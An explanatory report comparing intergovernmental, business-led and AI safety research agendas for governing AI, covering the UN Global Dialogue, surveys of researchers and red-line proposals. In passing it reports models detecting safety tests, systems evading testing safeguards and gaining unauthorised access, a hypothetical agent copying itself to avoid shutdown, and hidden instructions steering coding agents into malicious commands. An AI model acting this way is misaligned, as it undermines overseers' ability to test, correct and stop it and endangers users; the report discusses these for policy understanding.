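# How intergovernmental and business-led AI governance agendas differ from AI safety priorities

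## Who sets the agendas for governing AI?

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, institutions and voluntary commitments that people use to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Governments negotiate some of these in international organisations, and companies work out others among themselves. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI supply both with evidence and warnings. All three groups say that AI needs governing, but they start from different problems.

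Before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the United Nations asked governments, companies, universities, civil society groups and technical bodies what the meeting should cover. It received more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which is help for countries that lack the skills, computing power and institutions to use and regulate AI. Most other groups ranked safety first, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies.

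That result needs careful interpretation, because respondents chose up to four of seven themes, and the theme "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" is broad enough to cover both a chatbot that gives wrong answers and a system that escapes its operators' control. The order of priorities still matters in practice, because the AI Dialogue meets for at most two days a year.

### Three groups and their powers

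Intergovernmental bodies have states as their members and can adopt resolutions and treaties. Examples are the UN General Assembly, the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of whose members are rich countries. A UN General Assembly resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), set up the AI Dialogue and a scientific panel of 40 members. A resolution of this kind records what governments have agreed but does not legally require them to regulate AI, whereas a treaty binds the states that ratify it. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Michal Natorski (2025) identifies the EU's AI Act as the first international regulation of AI with legal force, and uses "soft law" for the commitments that states make in multilateral forums, which no court enforces.

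Business-led bodies are forums or associations that companies fund or steer. The best known is the World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual meeting in Davos. The Frontier Model Forum brings together leading AI developers, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a technology trade association in Washington. None of them can pass laws, but their members build and sell AI systems, so a practice that the large companies share is effectively in force before any legislature has discussed it. These bodies also work through technical standards. In its submission to the UN, CCIA (2026) asked governments to base their national rules on voluntary standards from bodies such as ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, an international committee for AI standards.

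Company practice sometimes becomes law. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated "frontier AI safety frameworks", which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most such risk management was still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of these practices legal requirements.

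AI safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. They work in universities, in independent institutes such as FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and inside AI companies. They can publish evidence and appeals but have no authority to make anyone act on them, and some make no appeals. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from more than 100 experts, makes no policy recommendations. Casper and Mindermann (2026) likewise present *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* as a scientific consensus on research, not a policy document.

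Evidence can still influence people who hold more power. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several AI companies, without a government order, added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### The basic terms

An agenda is the set of matters that a body treats as needing discussion or action, in the order of weight it gives them. For the AI Dialogue the General Assembly listed seven themes:

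- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity between countries
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the interoperability of governance approaches
- human rights
- transparent and accountable AI systems under human oversight
- open-source software, along with openly available data and models

A list like this gives the contents of an agenda but says little about the weights.

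Agendas are set partly by excluding topics and partly by grouping them. The General Assembly limited the AI Dialogue to non-military AI before anyone had proposed a topic. Its resolution asks two co-chairs, one from a developing and one from a developed country, to identify the main topics. In 2026 the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, proposed in a draft note to group the seven themes into four clusters, as IISD's *UN calls for inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reported. In the version that the United Nations published, one cluster joined safe AI systems with interoperability, so delegates worried about dangerous systems would share a discussion with delegates who wanted compatible rules. CCIA had asked for the same seven themes to be sorted into three groups, with safety alongside human rights and human oversight, and interoperability alone under the heading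 "AI Governance".

Natorski, following the political scientist John Ruggie, defines multilateral cooperation as cooperation among three or more states under general principles for how each should behave in a whole class of cases. A vote in the General Assembly is an example. In a multistakeholder process, companies, civil society and experts take part alongside governments, with or without equal rights. The AI Dialogue is multistakeholder in this sense. Companies, universities and civil society groups came to Geneva along with delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Both ministers and outside organisations could apply to co-chair the Dialogue's thematic discussions.

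CCIA asked for "equal footing" with governments, including a part in setting the agenda. Natorski argues, however, that states have kept the decisive say in agenda-setting and negotiation even where the process looks open to all. The resolution supports his argument. It calls for the co-chairs of the second AI Dialogue, in 2027, to hold intergovernmental consultations on which areas deserve priority. Contributions from other stakeholders are to be taken into account, but states reach the agreement.

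Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change every few months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was an example in mid-2026. It went offline in June after a US government directive about cybersecurity and later came back, according to Hindustan Times' *Innovation exists everywhere, opportunity does not*.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, could copy itself to outside servers and keep running after its developer has tried to shut it down. Casper and Mindermann treat behaviours that already hamper safety tests, such as models detecting that they are being tested, as early warnings of loss of control.

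Writers disagree about how severe a situation must be to count as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues require that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this wording because it confines the term to catastrophic cases. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) collects alternatives, including a looser definition that requires only that human oversight fail to constrain an autonomous system and that the consequences be unintended and potentially catastrophic. The same paper adds that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. Officials who put loss of control on an agenda may therefore have quite different events in mind.

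Capacity-building means giving countries the skills, computing power, data and institutions to use, develop and govern AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for $3 billion to do this in developing countries (Digital Watch, *Keynote-António Guterres*). CCIA values capacity-building as a way to get more people and firms using AI, while Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, mean mainly the ability to govern it: trained regulators, judges, auditors and procurement officials, and tools for testing models in local languages. In their view, a country without such people cannot carry out a safety policy at all, which makes the contrast between "capacity first" and "safety first" less sharp than the UN's ranking suggests.

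Interoperability means that complying with one country's AI rules counts towards complying with another's. For example, if two countries each require a company to report an accident involving its AI system, and both accept the same form, the company writes only one report. The OECD has drawn up a common framework for reporting AI incidents with this consistency in mind. In its submission to the UN, the OECD (2026) argued for compatible rules because divergent definitions and reporting duties raise costs and make efforts to reduce risk less effective. CCIA puts much more emphasis on cost, especially for small firms.

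### Where the groups overlap

Many people belong to more than one of the three groups. Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel with Maria Ressa of the Philippines. Governments helped produce his report. Leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England mandated it, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel, and the UK's AI Security Institute supplied part of the secretariat. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed a draft. The writers kept full discretion over the content.

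The *Singapore Consensus* comes from an even more mixed group. Singapore organised the meeting behind it in May 2026. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum sat on the steering committee with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The contributors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, of the British, Korean and Japanese government institutes for AI safety or security, of the EU's AI Office and of the UN Development Programme. All of them took part as individuals, so their involvement does not commit their employers, but company employees did help to write the safety researchers' agenda. Supheakmungkol Sarin, who with two co-authors calls capacity-building the foundation of AI governance, also contributed.

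Rebecca Finlay is hard to assign to a single group. She heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies founded in 2016, and she wrote *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) as one of the leaders of the AI Dialogue's discussion on that theme.

Companies also regularly take part in intergovernmental bodies. The ITU has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, including companies. The OECD lets bodies that represent companies, trade unions, technical experts and civil society join its member states' meetings on AI. When the OECD helped the G7 design a reporting framework for developers of advanced AI, leading developers informed the work, so they helped shape the form they now use to report. The executives on the programme in Geneva included Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Yossi Matias of Google Research. Participation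 is only weak evidence of influence, though, and doesn't prove whose priorities prevailed.

Members of each group also disagree with one another. States adopted the resolution on the AI Dialogue by consensus, but the General Assembly needed a recorded vote, 117 to two, to appoint the scientific panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. In industry, CCIA wants the AI Dialogue to avoid binding frameworks, while Claire Melamed of the UN Foundation told Hindustan Times that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both asked governments to help set guardrails. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since someone can call for guardrails in general and still oppose a particular binding rule. Academics disagree more openly. In *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, Joanna Bryson (2026) asked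 the UN for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat" and for a focus on human accountability and legal liability. It is therefore safer to attribute a priority to a named body or document than to "governments", "industry" or "the safety community".

### Five questions for reading an agenda

Documents from such different sources are hard to compare as they stand. Five questions make it easier.

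1. Which goal or harm comes first? The stated purpose can matter more than the order of the items. Safe AI systems stand first among the seven themes of the AI Dialogue, but the UN General Assembly set up the whole exercise so that AI would contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and help close digital divides.

2. Who must act? An agenda can put the work on states, on the developers who design AI systems, on the firms that deploy them, or on those who pay for research. CCIA complains that national laws often blur the line between developers and deployers. Casper and Mindermann spread responsibility for AI agents over both, and add cloud providers and the open-source community.

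3. Do the duties bind? The verbs usually give the answer. In its resolution the General Assembly "invites", "requests" and "encourages". It uses "requires" only for candidates to the scientific panel, who have to disclose their conflicts of interest.

4. Over what time horizon? Bengio and colleagues consider AI capabilities up to 2030 and think it plausible that progress will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. Casper and Mindermann put open-weight models, which anyone can download, at 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. The AI Dialogue meets once a year. A dangerous capability could thus appear in a leading company's model after one session and be free to download before the next.

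5. What does the agenda leave out? An omission may be a sign of indifference, or it may be a division of labour. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. Its writers say they narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly so as to complement the UN's scientific panel. Military AI, which the General Assembly kept out of the AI Dialogue, has forums of its own, among them the talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where, as Natorski notes, states have struggled to agree.

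## What do AI safety researchers want governed first?

AI safety researchers generally want governments and companies to deal first with the most capable AI systems, before those systems reach the public. They worry most about harms that could kill a great many people or be irreversible, such as an engineered pandemic or losing control of AI. They agree much less about the remedy. Some ask for research and better tests, while others want binding international limits or a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at any cognitive work.

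### The case for acting before release

AI safety researchers begin with testing, because AI systems are gaining abilities faster than anyone is learning to measure them. Bengio and colleagues reported that by the end of 2025, AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Over the same period, safety tests became less reliable because models more often recognised that they were being tested. In an example given by Casper and Mindermann, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model remarked on the testing so often that Apollo concluded its results could not provide reliable evidence of alignment, meaning whether the model acts as people intend. Developers now also use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, so their staff may struggle to check that oversight. The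 UN's scientific panel warned in June 2026 that AI was outpacing scientific understanding, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*.

Weak tests matter more when the damage can't be repaired afterwards. A regulator can order a recall of a dangerous car, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, because anyone may have downloaded a copy. Users can also remove its safeguards fairly easily. Casper and Mindermann think a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible "within months or years". They point out that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse from their own models, and that others are close to releasing similarly capable models with open weights.

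Loss of control would be the extreme case. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it, based on evidence from before December 2025. By September, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The same month, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 22 political leaders signed a statement that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Such access is not strictly a loss of control as long as people can still shut the system down, but it is a reason to check whether the February assessment still holds.

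An AI developer that holds a model back for more tests may lose customers to its rivals, while the added safety benefits everyone. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, call this a collective-action problem and conclude that voluntary action by developers is not enough. They asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks for severity. Competitive dynamics, the pressure to release AI systems quickly to stay ahead, tied for the highest score with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. A rule that bound only one company, or only one country's companies, would leave that pressure in place, which is why many researchers want limits to apply to every leading developer.

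The argument is least secure on whether there would be a warning. If a smaller disaster came first, governments might still react in time, and rules in advance would be less necessary. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts put the risk of a deadly AI-related global catastrophe five times higher if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this was because society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to kill 10% of the world's population, and some expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a disaster of that size.

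Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too soon, but may leave people exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive data. They do not say which mistake is worse. Someone can therefore accept the points about testing, irreversible harm and competition and still doubt that anyone yet knows which limits to set.

### What the main documents ask for

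The *Singapore Consensus* is a research plan. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the first edition at a conference in April 2025. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, sorted the work into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** measures how likely and how severe a harm is. An example is a study of how much a model helps a novice who wants to make a biological weapon.
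- **Development** covers how to specify what a system should do, build it that way and verify the result. Developers might, for instance, filter weapons-related material out of the training data.
- **Control** means monitoring a system after deployment and intervening when something goes wrong, for example by stopping an AI agent in the middle of a task.

In the 2026 edition, Casper and Mindermann added societal resilience, previously a small part of control, as a fourth area. They explain that growing misuse and malfunctions had shown the limits of prevention, so societies must also prepare for failures, for instance by fixing software vulnerabilities faster and screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA. Both editions exclude policy research, but neither presents technical work as sufficient. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents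 and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

The *International AI Safety Report* presents evidence but makes no recommendations. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses and the erosion of people's ability to make their own choices. They find the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media, but for risks that depend on future capabilities it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

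The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that the agreement would prohibit outright. Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, announced the call at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 people had signed it by then, including Bengio and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The call names dangers such as engineered pandemics and large-scale manipulation, but it does not specify what to forbid.

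In a statement from Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or unduly increase its own power. They also proposed that no system should carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, substantially help people build weapons of mass destruction, or mislead its developers about whether it could do any of these things.

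The one-sentence superintelligence statement that the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025 goes furthest. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, distinguished this from the temporary pause that an open letter had requested in 2023. When the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered the statement, more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the political left and right. The signatures are good evidence of a broad coalition but poor evidence of what safety researchers think, because anyone could sign.

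These documents differ most in whom they ask to act and by when.

| Document | What comes first | Who must act | Binding? | Time horizon | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Singapore Consensus*, Song and colleagues and Casper and Mindermann | Research on making general-purpose AI trustworthy | Researchers, their funders and developers | No | No deadline; new edition in 2026 | Policy research; narrow systems such as self-driving cars |
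| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues | Risks at the frontier of AI capabilities | Nobody in particular; it informs policymakers | No | Capabilities up to 2030 | Recommendations; bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Universally unacceptable risks | Governments, which would hold all advanced AI providers to the limits | Yes, with enforcement | End of 2026 | The red lines themselves |
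| Superintelligence statement, Future of Life Institute | Preventing unsafe superintelligence | Not specified | Yes, a prohibition | Until both conditions hold | Who would enforce the ban, and how |

### The red lines deadline

Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline in the red lines call. On 23 November 2026, five weeks before the deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Even if they do, the framework could come eleven months late.

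The idea has gained support. In September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). The 22 political leaders who signed the September statement on frontier AI asked for mandatory testing before deployment, and asked UN members to explore an institution that would convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. But the statement is not binding and does not set those thresholds. Hindustan Times reports that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Without the United States and China, a common limit would not cover most of the leading developers, which would defeat its purpose.

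The missed deadline shows how slowly even sympathetic governments move compared with the technology. It does not prove that governments have rejected the idea of a treaty with enforcement, because fifteen months was very little time to agree on one.

### What AI researchers worry about

People who write or sign such documents usually already believe that the risks are severe. Surveys of AI researchers reach a much wider group, most of whom do not work on safety.

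The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about extreme outcomes since 2016. It conducted its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. According to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), one question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

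A team at University College London got a very different impression by asking a different question. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, invited 99,516 authors of AI-related papers in June and July 2024. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the share who started the survey, and they analysed 4,260 responses. One question asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. The researchers then sorted the answers into categories:

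- malicious use, 10.6%
- misuse through incorrect or inappropriate use, 9.9%
- misinformation, 8.8%
- effects on jobs, 7.1%
- bias, 4.5%
- alignment and control, 4.0%
- privacy, 4.0%
- existential risk, 3.4%

These results are compatible. A researcher can believe that AI has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and still name misinformation as the greatest worry, perhaps because it is already happening. Someone who names malicious use may be thinking of an engineered pandemic. The answers to the AI Impacts question show that many AI researchers take extreme outcomes seriously, though few put them first when answering the London question.

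Both surveys have weaknesses beyond low response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's method. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts itself cautions that researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less than they used to. The London survey has a similar gap, with 77% of respondents in universities or research organisations. Both surveys' answers also date from 2024, which is old for this field.

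The expert panel that Saeri and colleagues assembled in late 2025 comes closer to representing the people who work on governing AI. It included researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, so the experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. No risk came near a majority when the experts each chose three top concerns, with 26.8% including weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% the centralisation of power, 22.1% disinformation and 21.6% dangerous capabilities.

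On average, the panel's experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments take no additional measures. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. This threshold is far lower than human extinction, so the figures are not comparable with those from AI Impacts.

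The only more recent data on researchers' opinions come from a small poll. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published on AI. Nearly 40% wanted developers of the most advanced systems to slow down, according to Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same poll, reports that more than half wanted them to slow down or stop. About 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet most thought the main dangers lay in how people use AI and in its effects on society, and nearly half expected its long-term impact to be good. With so few respondents, these percentages could easily be off by ten points.

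Safety researchers thus seem to differ from other AI researchers more in how they rank priorities than in whether they think a catastrophe is possible. None of these surveys used the same questions for both groups, so the size of the difference is unknown. Both groups are concerned about deliberate misuse by people. It came first in the London survey and in the Delphi panel's top concerns, and Casper and Mindermann begin their list of policy areas with cyber misuse and biological and chemical security.

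Two thirds of the London respondents, drawn from AI researchers at large, agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world impacts. The Delphi panel assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It assigned much less to users and the public, whom it judged the most vulnerable.

### Catastrophe or present harms

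Some academics think safety researchers have the order wrong. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the field has favoured speculative, long-term risks over immediate harms that affect some people more than others. The ranking depends on who is asked. In their survey, 8% of women named bias as their main worry, compared with 4% of men, and 81% of respondents were men. O'Donovan and colleagues also argue that a few powerful voices dominate public debate about AI and narrow it to extreme promises and threats. On this view, policymakers should work on the risks that already concern researchers and the public, including misinformation, the use of people's data without consent and cybercrime.

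Joanna Bryson took a harder line in her submission to the UN, dismissing any existential threat from AI itself in favour of human accountability and legal liability. The phrase "AI itself" warrants caution because a company whose product causes harm would benefit if people saw the product as an independent force and the company as a bystander.

Safety researchers can accept that point and keep most of their case. A terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen is a human with legal responsibility, and so is the executive who released the model without adequate safeguards, but that does not make the catastrophe any smaller. Liability also works mainly after the event. The threat of a lawsuit deters careless companies, but no company could compensate the victims of a global pandemic, and no court could restore control over a system that people can no longer stop. For harms on that scale,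 accountability has to include duties before release, such as independent tests.

The stronger part of Bryson's objection is about the evidence. A median estimate of 10% shows that concern about extinction or disempowerment extends beyond a fringe, but not that the estimate is right. Nobody has observed such an event, and people who know how to build AI don't necessarily know how to forecast its effects on civilisation. Bengio and colleagues focused on frontier risks because the science there is least developed and careful analysis adds most. That is a reasonable way to allocate research, but it does not by itself justify governments spending more time on those risks than on harms with better evidence.

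The two sides also share more priorities than one would expect from their arguments. Casper and Mindermann include sexual deepfakes, child abuse images and the effects of chatbots on vulnerable users among their priorities, as well as loss of control. They judge the science of child safety to be comparatively mature and say the field still lacks common standards, adoption and safeguards that people cannot easily remove. A ministry could therefore act on abuse images now while funding research on loss of control. Incident reporting and independent testing would help with both, though time and money are still limited.

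### Tests, red lines or a ban

Researchers who do put preventing catastrophe first disagree mainly about what to do while the tests remain unreliable. One camp wants to improve testing and transparency before governments set any limits. An inspector cannot enforce a limit that nobody can measure, and Casper and Mindermann still list defining clear, usable red lines for loss of control as a research task. A ban on superintelligence would be even harder to enforce, because AI systems improve gradually and unevenly, and a developer might not know which training run would cross the line. The signatories of the call for a ban also did not say who would decide whether scientists broadly agree or whether the public supports the technology.

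Supporters of a ban argue instead that if no test can show a system is safe, companies should not build it. The disagreement is about the burden of proof. The superintelligence statement would prohibit development until scientists are satisfied that it is safe, whereas testing and transparency rules would normally let companies go ahead unless a test reveals a danger, which a model may hide if it recognises the test.

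The Delphi experts thought that pragmatic, cost-effective measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe caused by dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to about 12% by 2030. People could use this estimate to argue for either gradual regulation or a ban, because the reduction is large but the remaining risk is still about 12%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the measures undefined, so the experts may have imagined very different policies.

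The camps overlap. Max Tegmark helped steer the *Singapore Consensus*, which contains no call for a ban, and the institute he works with released the superintelligence statement. Bengio signed the red lines call and chairs a report that makes no recommendations. What a researcher signs depends partly on whether the document aims to summarise the science or to change policy.

Any binding limit on rival companies or states would also need a way to detect cheating. Casper and Mindermann recommend research on mechanisms built into computer hardware that would let a company or state prove it is keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets. Until something like this works, a government that stops its own developers has to trust that its rivals have stopped theirs.

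## What do intergovernmental bodies put first?

Most intergovernmental bodies put development first. They focus on how more countries can gain access to AI and benefit from it, and treat safety as a condition to meet in the process. In 2026, though, the UN's own scientific panel pushed loss of control over AI much higher on the UN's agenda, while the United States and China drew other governments towards their own forums.

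### Development first, with safety attached

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a general agreement on digital cooperation and AI, in September 2024. It led to both the AI Dialogue and the scientific panel. According to the UN's FAQ on the panel, the AI Dialogue's task is to examine how cooperation on AI can speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals while managing risks, upholding human rights and narrowing the gaps between and within countries.

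The Compact does touch on control. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quotes a passage in which states undertake "to identify and mitigate risks and to ensure human oversight of technology" and add that this should advance sustainable development and human rights. "Human oversight" could mean that an engineer can shut down a runaway AI agent or that a clerk checks an algorithm's decision on a welfare claim, and a government can support the phrase while thinking only of the second meaning.

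On 2 July 2026 the ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, launched the AI for Good Global Commission with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. The commission has about 44 members, including heads of state, heads of UN agencies and company executives. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the commission follows the model of an earlier one on broadband, and that its priority is the divide facing the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. The ITU's AI for Good summit the following week treated safety as technical work, with sessions on testing, deepfakes and the security of AI agents.

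The G7's priorities are similar to those of other intergovernmental bodies, although its members are rich and include the United States. When its leaders met at Évian in France in June, their most concrete commitments on AI concerned children. They promised age-appropriate chatbots, coordinated measures against AI-generated child abuse images, and compatible rules among advanced economies. Their other discussions of AI centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

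The G7 also has an instrument aimed directly at advanced AI, the Hiroshima AI Process, which it began in 2023. Developers use its reporting framework to describe how they manage risks. An updated framework came out in May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers, but Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders did not refer to the process in their texts a month later. In July, people who discussed the update described new data sources and an effort to get developers to use the OECD's categories for AI incidents. This suggests that the work continues, but that officials now handle it rather than heads of government.

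All of these instruments are non-binding, so they depend on governments or companies choosing to follow them. The same is true of two older texts, the OECD's 2019 AI Principles and UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI.

Guterres's proposals in Geneva in July illustrate how many issues compete for attention on the intergovernmental agenda. He asked for a pledge on child safety, assured access to AI for developing countries, and renewable energy for every AI data centre by 2030. He also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons.

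### Why the agendas look like this

These priorities partly reflect each organisation's purpose. The ITU deals with telecommunications, so its officials naturally see a gap in connectivity. The General Assembly gave the scientific panel and the AI Dialogue a development purpose, so an ambassador who wants to discuss a training run in California has to connect it to development. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) traces the pattern to 2019 and argues that the UN has consistently treated the spread of AI as inevitable and necessary, and has asked only how more countries can take part while managing the risks.

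An intergovernmental body's membership also affects its priorities. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13, according to figures in the panel's report. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. So nearly all of the UN's 193 members use frontier AI without building it. Their governments have no frontier developers to inspect, but their schools, hospitals and tax offices may soon depend on foreign models.

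Consensus then favours topics that no government needs to oppose. Almost every government can support training more engineers, but a limit on frontier models would fall mainly on companies in two countries, and either country could withhold its consent. Autonomous weapons may have dropped off the agenda for a similar reason. The UN AI Advisory Body, the expert group that proposed the panel and the AI Dialogue in 2024, warned that such weapons raise serious legal, security and humanitarian questions. A year later, the General Assembly adopted its resolution by consensus, restricting both new institutions to civilian AI.

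Consensus does not always remove the alarming parts, however, as the panel's own report demonstrates.

### What "safe" can mean

Intergovernmental texts often group safety with security and trustworthiness, as in "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", a theme of the AI Dialogue. Governments can all agree to the phrase because it covers several quite different problems.

The panel describes how a hospital translation system, working into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a sentence about intravenous insecticides. The error happened because the system was bad at Tigrinya, not because it had a hostile user or goals of its own. The remedy is better data and local testing.

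Security is a separate concern because a system may work well for honest users and still need defending against dishonest ones. Attackers who hid instructions in documentation or code got widely used AI coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

Loss of control would be a third problem, and local glossaries and firewalls don't address it. An AI agent that translates perfectly and resists every hacker might still disobey its instructions so that people can't shut it down.

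The G7 leaders used "safety" in yet another sense when they promised children a safer digital space. All these meanings are legitimate, but having "safety" on the agenda doesn't necessarily mean that anyone will discuss catastrophic risk.

### How the UN chose its scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Its job is to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI once a year and to publish shorter briefs when it sees a need, but it has no power to regulate.

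Anyone except UN system employees could apply between 25 September and 31 October 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the applications. The criteria in the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* were expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary perspective, and regional and gender balance. Reviewers also gave "due consideration" to governments' nominations. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer.

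Guterres proposed the final list of 21 men and 19 women, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They include two Americans and two Chinese, and come from universities, companies, civil society and technical organisations. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain gave money or other support, as did the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor.

UN officials do not review or approve the panel's findings, but the panel is not wholly separate from the UN. The UN's digital office coordinates the panel's secretariat, which includes staff from the ITU and UNESCO, and all three bodies also screened the candidates. McNeil writes that the panel's claim to independence needs "further substantiation". The arrangement does not show that anyone interfered, and the panel's findings on control would be surprising if the UN were intent on promoting AI.

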